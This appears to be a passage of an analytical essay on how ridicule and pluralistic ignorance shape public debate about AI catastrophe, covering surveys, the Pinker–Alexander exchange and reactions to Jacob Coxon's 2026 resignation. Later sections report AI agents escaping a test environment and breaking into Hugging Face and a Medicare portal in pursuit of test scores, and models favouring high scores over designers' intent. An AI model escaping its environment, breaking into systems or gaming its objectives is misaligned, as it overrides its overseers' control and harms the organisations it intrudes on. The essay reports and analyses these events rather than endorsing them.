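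Pluralistic ignorance can also hide doubts about a danger. In an organisation whose members are expected to worry about AI, someone who thinks the worry is exaggerated may stay quiet for the same reason. The public then hears more agreement about the danger than there is.

### Academics and unidentified objects

In 2023, Marissa Yingling, Charlton Yingling and Bethany Bell published a survey of American university faculty about UFOs, officially called unidentified aerial phenomena (UAP). Many academics find the subject embarrassing. UVA Today's *Despite Stigma, UFO Survey Finds 19% of Academics Say They’ve Had Strange Sightings* (2023) reports that the researchers emailed nearly 40,000 academics and got 1,549 replies. Many recipients seem to have thought the email was spam, and one wrote back, "Tenure might be tricky for you – good luck."

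About 19 per cent of the academics surveyed said they or someone close to them had observed something that might count as a UAP. One respondent who claimed two sightings said people had thought them "crazy or lying", and added, "so now I'm silent". According to The Register's *Nearly 1 in 5 academics admit close encounters of the anomalous kind* (2023), 64 per cent of respondents thought it very important or essential for academics to be involved in research on the subject. Yet fewer than 1 per cent had ever done any, according to Live Science's *The government is very serious about UFOs*. Darrell Evans of Purdue University, who wrote the article, attributes the gap partly to fear of ridicule, lost funding and damaged careers.

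Only about 4 per cent of the people who received the survey answered it, and those who did were probably more interested in UFOs than their colleagues. The percentages therefore can't be applied to academics in general. Evans also studies UAP and wants universities to fund such work. Most academics have never researched most of the subjects they consider important, so the gap may be due more to a lack of training or grants than to fear.

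A 2024 follow-up gives more direct evidence of a penalty. Live Science reports that about 28 per cent of respondents said they might vote against tenure for a colleague who did UAP research, even when they thought the subject deserved study. They might do so because they think everyone else disapproves, or because they want to protect their department's reputation. Such votes would lead an observer to overestimate how many academics think the subject worthless.

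Academics surveyed about UAP were more willing to research the subject if colleagues they considered reputable did so too, according to the publisher's press release, *Unidentified aerial phenomena observations reported by almost one fifth of academic survey respondents* (2023). They may have been partly worried about their own reputations. They could also have sensibly taken their colleagues' involvement as evidence that the subject was worth studying.

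Academics in other fields also fear social penalties. *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* asked professors how much they worried about the consequences of openly sharing their beliefs about empirical questions. Their average ratings were 64 for attacks on social media, 55 for ostracism by their peers and only 18 for being fired. Untenured professors were not significantly more worried about being fired than tenured ones. Job protections such as tenure may therefore not be enough to make people speak freely.

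### Speaking about AI

The preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that experts and the public were increasingly discussing AI's dangers, but that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about some of the most severe ones. The Center hoped the statement would "overcome this obstacle and open up discussion", and create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures take those risks seriously.

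A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and knows that the others know that they know it. Common knowledge is the right remedy for pluralistic ignorance. Researchers could have learned from an anonymous poll that many of their colleagues were worried, but the statement's public list of signatories also showed them who was willing to be associated with the worry. The first names on it were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, so anyone who mocked a young researcher for repeating the statement's one sentence would be mocking them too.

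The preface doesn't explain why these concerns were difficult to voice. Ridicule is a likely reason, but people may also have been unsure of their facts or reluctant to criticise an employer. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies complained of confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation. Those obstacles would have remained even if audiences had been friendlier.

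We know more from recent surveys about what AI researchers think than about whether they are afraid to say it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. AI safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the other two groups of participants also leaned towards agreement, averaging 3.95 and 3.71. Yet 42 per cent of participants agreed that AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual tasks, was too far away to be worth worrying about. At least 19 per cent must have agreed with both statements, so someone who agreed with the first was not necessarily alarmed.

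Tech Brew (2025) quotes another survey of AI researchers, which describes the field's wide range of views as "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". The complaint is that a few people dominate the debate, not that others are afraid to join it. Either problem would give the public a misleading idea of what researchers think.

Journalists report that people in the industry are more frank in private. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) claims to describe bluntly what the people building AI say privately and, more carefully, in public. It also reports a study in which 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 12 per cent, even with efforts to reduce the risk. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, which is far less than extinction. The study shows that many researchers will give such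 an estimate when asked, but not whether they would volunteer it to a sceptical colleague.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. Zeteo, an American news outlet, reported that many people still working at AI companies then agreed with him, "as if they had long known the dangers and had been holding it in". Coxon's warning may have ended a case of pluralistic ignorance, but some of these people worked on AI safety and may have said similar things before to smaller audiences. Zeteo mocked the people it quoted for speaking so late and for continuing to work at the companies. Of a former Google DeepMind researcher who had worked on the problem, it wrote, "Evidently, he never figured out how to stop that." Some of the criticism was fair, but an employee who read it might have concluded that speaking up late would attract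 more mockery than staying silent.

A survey testing whether fear of ridicule keeps AI researchers quiet would have to ask them what they believe, what they think their colleagues believe, and what they have said in public. A large difference between the first two answers would be evidence of pluralistic ignorance. The people running the survey could then tell some participants what their colleagues actually believe and see whether those participants became more willing to speak.

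### Ridicule of true warnings

None of these experiments tested ridicule of a warning that later proved right. Orosz and colleagues used a false conspiracy theory, and Vraga and colleagues used misinformation. This was reasonable because they wanted to know how to correct false beliefs, and misleading people about a real danger would be unethical. But as a result, they could not find out whether ridicule works better on false beliefs than on true ones.

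There is little reason to expect ridicule to work better against false claims than against true ones. If it works because listeners don't want to resemble a foolish-looking group, it only has to make the group look foolish, and a skilled comedian can do that to people who are right. If a joke works by discouraging counter-arguments, it will also discourage the ones that would have shown the joke was unfair.

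Rational argument has some advantage here, because anyone arguing against a true warning has to use a false premise or a bad inference, which others can find. But the advantage is not guaranteed. Orosz and colleagues admit that their rational speech may have worked because it contained many numbers and sounded logical, as a false argument also can, rather than because people followed its reasoning.

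In an invented example, 10 of 100 warnings are true, and 40 per cent of the public believes each one. Comedians mock all 100, and belief in each falls to 35 per cent. People are now more accurate on average, because they are closer to the truth about the 90 false warnings and further from it about the 10 true ones. General advice to be more sceptical would have had the same effect. People still believe the true warnings as much as the false ones, so they are no better at telling which ten to act on. Ridicule could help with that only if comedians mocked just the warnings that somebody had already examined and found false.

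Researchers could safely test whether ridicule affects true and false warnings equally by using old warnings that most people have forgotten. In 1969, for example, a scientist warned in *Nature* that polywater, a supposed new form of water, might convert the oceans into more of itself. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Researchers could pair false alarms like this one with forgotten warnings that came true, after checking that both kinds sounded equally plausible to the public. They could then show participants the warnings with a mocking reply, a reasoned reply or no reply, and tell everyone the truth at the end. If mockery lowered belief in both kinds equally while argument lowered it more for the false alarms, that would be good evidence that people should prefer argument to mockery.

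Even that experiment would not measure the effect of ridicule on people who might speak. In the example with 100 warnings, someone who knew the subject could still come forward with evidence and show the public which ten were true. If ridicule keeps such people quiet, the public loses that chance as well.

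## How has ridicule been used in the dispute over AI catastrophe?

Warnings that machines might take over are about as old as computers. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said in a lecture in Manchester that once machines could think, they would probably soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. He expected opposition, partly from intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

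Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a more specific warning in the journal Science in May 1960. He feared that a machine might carry out the purpose people gave it so quickly that they could not stop it when they realised they had wanted something else. One of his examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM.

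Samuel replied in Science that September, in an article subtitled "A Refutation". He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. The reply was blunt, but it engaged with Wiener's argument by identifying a premise and rejecting it. It was incomplete, because Wiener's argument did not depend on the machine having a will, and a programmer can write rules without foreseeing what follows from them, as Samuel had done with the program that beat him. Still, anyone who read both articles could see where the two men disagreed.

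### Mars, Luddites and the briefing room

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His argument was that a problem may be too distant for anyone to work on usefully yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied that it was as if people were already planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. The two men disagreed about how soon powerful AI would arrive and how long the preparations would take. An argument like Ng's can go out of date, so people who repeat it have to check whether the problem is still distant.

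The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its 2015 Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because they feared for their livelihoods. The foundation singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, although its president said he did not think either man was personally a Luddite. Musk had helped found OpenAI a few weeks before the announcement. By giving the award, the foundation treated a claim that one technology could be dangerous as hostility to technology in general, which is easier to ridicule.

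In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if anyone built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. Peter Doocy of Fox News read the prediction at a White House briefing and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that it did not sound good. Reporters laughed, and she joked about his delivery before saying that the administration had a process for dealing with the risks of AI. Some of the laughter was probably at Doocy's deadpan question. The laughter did not keep the government from acting, and that October President Biden signed an order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests.

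### A book with a blunt title

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that engineers train modern AI systems instead of designing them in detail, and so cannot choose exactly what the systems will pursue. In their view, a superintelligent machine with goals even slightly different from human goals would want resources that people need, and people would lose the struggle for them. The title doesn't predict that anyone will build such a machine, but it says without qualification that everyone would die if someone did.

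The book became a bestseller, and reviewers responded to it in very different ways. In The New York Times, Stephen Marche compared reading it to being shut in a room with annoying students who are trying magic mushrooms for the first time. His complaint is about the style and doesn't show that the argument is wrong. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker called such doomsayers useful idiots because their warnings make AI companies' products sound more powerful than they are. The philosopher William MacAskill, who also thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, objected that the book's argument relied on a sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelming ones, when gradual progress would give people chances to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer this objection by defending the jump or arguing that gradual progress would not help.

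### Four replies to Jacob Coxon's warning

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and reports of other break-ins by AI agents followed over the summer. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger added that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent. Coxon's posts had 173 million views by late September, Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*.

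The American website Defector replied with mockery, calling the claims "laughable on their face" when applied to the AI products now on sale and assuring readers that "Autocorrect will not be exterminating humanity". The joke is right about today's chatbots but doesn't address Coxon's warning, which was about systems that he expected to become superhuman in the next few years.

Defector then argued, more seriously, that people who predict doom while continuing to build AI want the public to accept the technology as inevitable, so that the only remaining question is how to build it. It answered that people can decide together not to permit any technology that could exterminate them. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can stop AI, but it gives no reason to think the danger is unreal, and a person who believed in the danger would have more reason to agree with it. The article also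 claims that alarmists in the industry overwhelmingly do not want AI to slow down. But Johnston reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called in July for ways to pace its development.

The British magazine *Prospect* wrote that the real counter-argument was "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". It traced the fear of artificial beings from *Frankenstein* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play about rebellious robots to the *Terminator* films, and argued that the industry had exploited this tradition. It quoted the linguist Emily Bender's complaint that journalists treat people in the industry as experts while ignoring critics or confining them to a "sceptics box".

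Bender has a point that someone who trains language models may know little about how governments, armies or epidemics would respond to them. A news programme that questions only engineers will miss that part of the subject. But a warning can be badly framed and still be true. A century of stories about murderous robots may explain why the public listens, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real, just as H. G. Wells's novel didn't affect whether uranium could explode. Prospect also accepted that malicious people could use AI to disrupt the internet or perhaps to help make biological weapons, so it disagreed with Coxon mainly about whether AI itself could become powerful enough to displace everyone.

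Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, attributed the warnings to the subculture they came from. In a New York Times column quoted in Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, he argued that apocalyptic talk by leading AI figures does not mean they have seen evidence that others haven't. It reflects how "Rationalists always think about A.I.", because people in that movement take it for granted that AI will rapidly transform the world. Newport's point is reasonable, since fifty researchers who all took a belief from the same few essays provide much weaker evidence than fifty who reached it independently. But this doesn't count against their reasons. Newport's explanation also fits some people badly. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades building neural networks before he began warning about them, and when the BBC asked him about Hubinger's figure, he said it was "not unreasonable", according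 to Prospect.

Newport also accuses AI companies of "doom trolling", or frightening people about a product's power in order to impress investors. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* admits there is some logic to this, since years of gloomy predictions by executives have not stopped investors from giving their companies huge sums. But it objects that nobody has explained how an employee who attacks his company while resigning is marketing it. It also cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2026. The poll is weaker evidence than the resignation, because a company could alarm the public and still attract investors.

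In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accuses people who warn of AI catastrophe of repeated failure. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who called their forecasts wrong "nearly without exception" and compared their way of thinking to erotic Harry Potter fan fiction. (Yudkowsky has written Harry Potter fan fiction.) Mock argues that they expect politicians to behave like rational players in a game, and so did not foresee how a real government would try to seize a technology they had described as all-powerful. Marcus adds that by exaggerating what AI could do, they helped make its developers rich.

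A record of failed forecasts is a legitimate reason to doubt a forecaster, and anyone can check that record if the critic lists the forecasts. Critics' own claims can be checked in the same way. In 2025 Marcus listed problems with language models: they made illegal chess moves, struggled with unfamiliar problems and had no stable model of the world. He also wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which they acted without human intervention, and that he saw no evidence that they could outcompete people except in menial work such as completing code. The break-ins of 2026 and the models' results in mathematics have made those last two statements out of date. His main prediction was that nobody would solve all the problems on his list within three years, a period that ends in 2028.

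Unlike most people who mock such warnings, Marcus wants much more work on AI safety, and says that even 10 or 20 years would not be a lot of time. He fears that after premature alarms, nobody will listen to a real one.

### The weirdo argument

Many people who worry about AI belong to the rationalist movement, which Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, or to effective altruism, which tries to apply similar principles to charity. Singal calls the attempt to discredit them for belonging to these groups "the weirdo argument". He grants that the description is partly fair, writing that these subcultures are mostly male and that some of their members in Berkeley practise polyamory and hold sex parties. He also discloses that he defends and donates to effective altruism and knows some of the people involved.

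Singal answers that the rationalists' oddness doesn't matter and that nobody should use it as a shortcut to discount their claims. He also applies the test to the people Newport contrasted with them, including the Chinese government and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Huang is better at short, confident statements than most rationalists, but he sells the chips that AI companies buy, so Singal thinks it silly to treat him as unbiased merely because he is calm.

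Singal is right about the arguments, which anyone can read without knowing how their authors live. It is harder to say whether a person's oddness is evidence about their judgement. Sometimes it is, as when someone has already made three false predictions of apocalypse. But living with several partners has no obvious connection with forecasting technology. Odd people are also likely to be among the first to raise any unfamiliar danger, real or imaginary, because conventional people are slower to take up an idea that may embarrass them. If both true and false warnings attract eccentrics early on, the presence of eccentrics doesn't show whether a warning is true.

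The argument also gets weaker as a warning spreads. By September 2026, Nobel laureates, senators and the heads of the largest AI companies had expressed some version of the concern. A critic who attributed all their views to the customs of Berkeley would have to show that those views came from there.

### Pinker and Alexander before 2026

The longest exchange of the year was between Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, and Scott Alexander, whose views on absurdity and persuasive cranks appear above. They had already disagreed in an email discussion about whether language models would keep improving as they grew, which Aaronson (2022) describes in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. Pinker, Marcus and two others were more impressed by the blunders of GPT-3, then a leading model, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

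In 2023 Pinker discussed the danger by email with the writer Richard Hanania, who published the exchange. The title of Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"* quotes Pinker's complaint about how people imagine intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* reprinted the harshest passage, in which Pinker wrote that discussions of the AI threat were cut off from every source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He said people began with a couple of assumptions and added one doubtful step after another, so that the reasoning "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". He thought this was an occupational hazard of a community that prided itself on "raw brainpower".

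The passage contains an argument as well as an insult, since a long chain of uncertain steps can be very unlikely even if each one sounds plausible. How unlikely depends on how doubtful the steps are, which the passage leaves out. A critic would also have to consider whether other routes lead to the same disaster, since the chances of separate routes add up.

### The challenge and the letter

On 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He wrote that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should defend his position against someone who would push back. Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, gives the stakes as $5,000 against $1,000, and the audience's vote was to decide the winner. Alexander also accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks on people who feared AI, such as claims that they were afraid only because they were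 male or that nobody could trust people with unconventional lifestyles.

Pinker declined the challenge six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published in the online magazine Quillette. He compared it to a duel and said that he chose to fire into the ground. He called staged debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and wrote that they reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward put-downs, and have results that depend on who buys tickets. He had taken part in only one, in which an opponent began by calling his hair effeminate. He also thought that people should bet on checkable predictions rather than on how well a speaker persuades a crowd.

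He apologised for any offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said he had never called him names. But he stood by his view that most of the doomsday scenarios were "preposterous". His chief example was the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that is told to make paperclips and uses human bodies as raw material. He added that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

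That distinction is sound, and Pinker kept to it better in the letter, where he mostly observed it, than he had in 2023, when he wrote about a community's bad habits. A joke about an idea can also hurt the reputation of people who hold it, even if the speaker doesn't intend it, which was part of Alexander's complaint.

IT之家, a Chinese technology news site that summarised the letter from a report in The Decoder, says Pinker conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not foreseen how recklessly companies would release them. He thought it ironic that many of the people driving this race came from the group that had warned about it. He took biological terrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He recommended careful safety engineering for these risks, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, and thought doomsday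 stories did not help.

### The written arguments

Alexander soon replied with an open letter of his own. He sorted Pinker's case into four arguments and promised to answer them before "directly impugning your honor".

Pinker objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity. He said people who predict doom extrapolate it from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

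Alexander answered that he needed only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. If each generation keeps improving on the last, one will eventually surpass people. He added that Pinker had been doubting further progress since 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Marcus had pointed out that the models could not say how many trophies are on a table after someone adds a third trophy to two others, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but they soon did. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially", and the models improved again. Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no good reason to think it will level off just below the human level.

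Current systems are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, but he also argued that a system that keeps improving should eventually surpass people even at the things it is relatively bad at. He reminded Pinker that Pinker had defended the existence of general intelligence in humans. Researchers have found something similar in rats, primates and birds.

Pinker's failed forecasts are good evidence against his confidence that the models would stall. They are weaker evidence for Alexander's conclusion, because nobody has a compelling argument that the models will level off far above the human level either. Higher scores also don't refute Pinker's point about observation, since they don't show that a model could work out how to build a new weapon without testing it. But the need for testing would limit a machine's speed of learning more than how dangerous it could become, since it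 could run experiments or ask people to run them.

Pinker also argued that the scenarios confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. According to IT之家, the paperclip story also assumes that a system would pursue one goal fanatically. LeCun had made the point about dominance with his orangutans. It is a good objection to anyone who thinks clever machines will want power because clever people do. Alexander's argument is different. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, describes him as arguing that a machine can acquire goals its builders never intended, because it generalises wrongly from its training or finds shortcuts to its rewards. Such a machine might do harm without seeking power. To answer this, Pinker would have to show that builders will catch the wrong goals in time.

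In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker joked that AI catastrophe scenarios require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. He expected engineers to build safety into AI step by step, as they have with other machines. The joke is one of his better ones because it rests on a premise that people can dispute. But his own letter weakens it, because if companies have released AI more recklessly than he expected, he has less reason to expect them to test it properly.

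According to Robbins, the two also disagree about whether people are safer because they supply the chips and electricity that the machines need. Pinker thinks they are, whereas Alexander expects people to hand over control of that supply themselves. Both could be right at different times, because people can switch off a machine today and still come to depend on its successors, as they have on the electricity grid.

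### Pinker's second reply

Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), an essay that takes almost an hour to read. Its title comes from a comic song about nuclear war by Tom Lehrer. The essay opens with a passage from *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write, in which a superintelligent machine covers the prairies with factories, infects nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones to kill the survivors. Pinker put the heading "Really? Really?" above the passage. The heading repeated a question Alexander had said he would enjoy asking Pinker on a stage, after each sentence of Pinker's own words that he read to him.

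Pinker then observed that the authors had called 2027 the most likely year at the time of publication, which was then about six weeks away. The remark is funny, and it appeals to something people can check. But in the passage he quotes, the machine kills people in mid-2030. Everyone being alive at the start of 2028 won't refute the scenario, though the forecast will look bad if AI is by then far behind the abilities it describes. The details make the story easier to laugh at and less probable, since any particular chain of events is less likely than the general outcome it illustrates. Someone could reject the drones and still believe that AI might kill everyone in some other way.

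Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to Robbins, Pinker called such figures "moods with decimal points". But calling a scenario preposterous also gives it a probability, a very low one. Neither Pinker nor Alexander got his estimate by counting past extinctions, so neither estimate should be treated as a measurement.

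Robbins awarded the contest to Pinker by two and a half points to one and told both men they had wasted their readers' time. She also noticed that they agreed on a lot. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it.

### Declining a debate and answering in writing

Pinker refused a live debate but publicly gave reasons against particular premises, and he gave a longer answer after Alexander replied. Alexander agreed that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He admitted that he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and, he joked, because California does not allow duels.

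A writer can skip the questions he finds hardest, whereas an opponent in a debate can keep asking them. So a critic who declines a debate should answer the hard questions in print, and readers can judge Pinker by whether he did. Another option is a format between the two, such as an exchange of short letters in which each side must answer one question from the other. Drexler and Smalley's exchange about molecular machines came close to this, and it showed which questions each man could not answer.

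Four days after his second essay, Pinker discussed the subject in a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026). The title suggests that the host was sympathetic. A friendly interview shares some of the faults he found in debates, since the host has chosen the audience, and it also lacks an opponent. This doesn't weaken his written arguments, but it makes "debates are bad for truth" a less complete explanation of which invitations he accepts.

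Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who helped stop a worldwide malware outbreak in 2017, came much closer to refusing discussion altogether. In *Top Cybersecurity Expert Calls AI Doomers "F\*\*king Stupid"*, Shapira describes their quarrel on X in October 2026. Hutchins claimed that Shapira thought nobody should bother with cybersecurity, a view Shapira had never expressed. When Shapira corrected him and invited him onto his podcast, Hutchins said he would "sooner watch paint dry" and blocked him.

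Even Hutchins, who declined to argue with Shapira, gave a reason. He said that superintelligence does not exist, so people can credit it with whatever ability they need to win the argument, like children arguing over whose imaginary superhero would win a fight. This is a fair objection to anyone who invents a new power each time a critic thinks of a defence. But Shapira had made a narrower claim, that people could not keep a superintelligent system confined to an isolated computer, and Hutchins could have asked which abilities it would need to escape. This account comes from Hutchins's opponent. Hutchins has made his case elsewhere, in a video arguing that fear of doom distorts priorities in cybersecurity.

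### Doomers, deniers and a hoax

People on both sides use labels that make opponents look foolish before they speak. "Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament. It also groups someone who is certain of extinction with someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent, although the second person's view may be closer to a sceptic's.

Johnston studied how such language spread after Coxon resigned. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, picked out dozens of accounts that attacked advocates of AI safety, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" and tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine were in use before the resignation, and each became much more common immediately after it. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the AI industry, the White House or political groups that oppose regulation. Around the same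 time, President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

Johnston suspects that the industry was pushing the campaign, but many people reacting separately to the same news could also produce a sudden rise. He chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so his figures cannot show whether its supporters behaved any better. He acknowledges that some of the attackers had no known ties to the industry, and that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI. Knowing who paid for a message, whether a warning or mockery, is a reason to check it carefully, but it cannot show whether the message is true.

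The opposite label is "denier", which The Nation uses in its headline, and Shapira writes of "doom denialists". The word recalls people who deny the Holocaust or climate change, so it implies that the evidence has settled the matter. That is reasonable for some of what The Nation discusses, because AI agents did break into other organisations' computers, and people who dismissed this as marketing were ignoring good evidence. But nobody has settled whether AI will cause human extinction, so someone who doubts it isn't denying an established fact. A headline about "AI risk" covers both claims, and a reader may think they are equally certain.

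The sharpest remarks in these months came from both sceptics and their opponents. Alexander wanted to watch Pinker squirm. The Nation reports that when someone asked the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to debunk an account of the Hugging Face incident, she replied that she had not spent decades on research to waste time on "the Cookie Monster not being real". Her joke was also a refusal to examine the account, and the comparison was odd because investigators had written a 91-page report on the incident.

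### What the events of 2026 count against

The events of 2026 count most clearly against the claim that AI systems cannot act on their own over a long task, but also against the idea that harm requires malice. Singal compares the agents at Hugging Face to the paperclip maximiser, on a much smaller scale, because they let nothing, including the law, distract them from their task. Their behaviour makes it harder to dismiss single-minded machines as an invention of philosophers, although they were pursuing a test score and could not have caused the catastrophe in the thought experiment.

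LeCun's reply about the off switch is also less convincing now. An off switch helps only if somebody knows when to use it, and OpenAI did not notice what its agents were doing until Hugging Face told it. Meredith Whittaker said in 2023 that there was no more evidence of the danger than in 1950. That may have been reasonable then, but it would be hard to defend now. Mother Jones reported in November that leading models had become superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and tended to prioritize high test scores over what their designers wanted.

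These break-ins don't show that extinction is likely. Breaking into computers falls far short of killing everyone, and people discovered and stopped these intrusions. In *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, Korman (2026) examines an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal and concludes that the real danger is mundane and that the companies make it worse by fixating on a future machine god. If he is right, ordinary security would prevent most of the harm. One would expect such break-ins if AI were on its way to escaping human control, but also if companies were careless with a powerful tool.

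Suppose someone gave extinction a 1 per cent chance beforehand, and thinks that incidents like these were three times as likely if AI is going to destroy humanity as if it isn't. She should raise her estimate to about 3 per cent. That is a large change for a government deciding how much to spend on prevention, and she would still expect humanity to survive. (The figures are invented, and someone who thinks the incidents were almost equally likely either way should hardly change her mind.)

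Much depends on whether AI will soon speed up its own development. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported on 5 November that progress at Anthropic, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones points out that Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the finding. OpenAI released fuller data later that month and found only a small increase on a similar measure. Recent gains also came with enormous increases in spending and computing power, which may not continue. Success on tests also does not always carry over to ordinary work.

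Some of the people who know the evidence best have nevertheless become more frightened. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as saying there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that "kills very large numbers of people" or of someone overthrowing the government. Either would be much less severe than extinction, and the magazine describes his timeline as an outlier among people who worry about AI. Most of them expect the extreme dangers in a few years, if at all.
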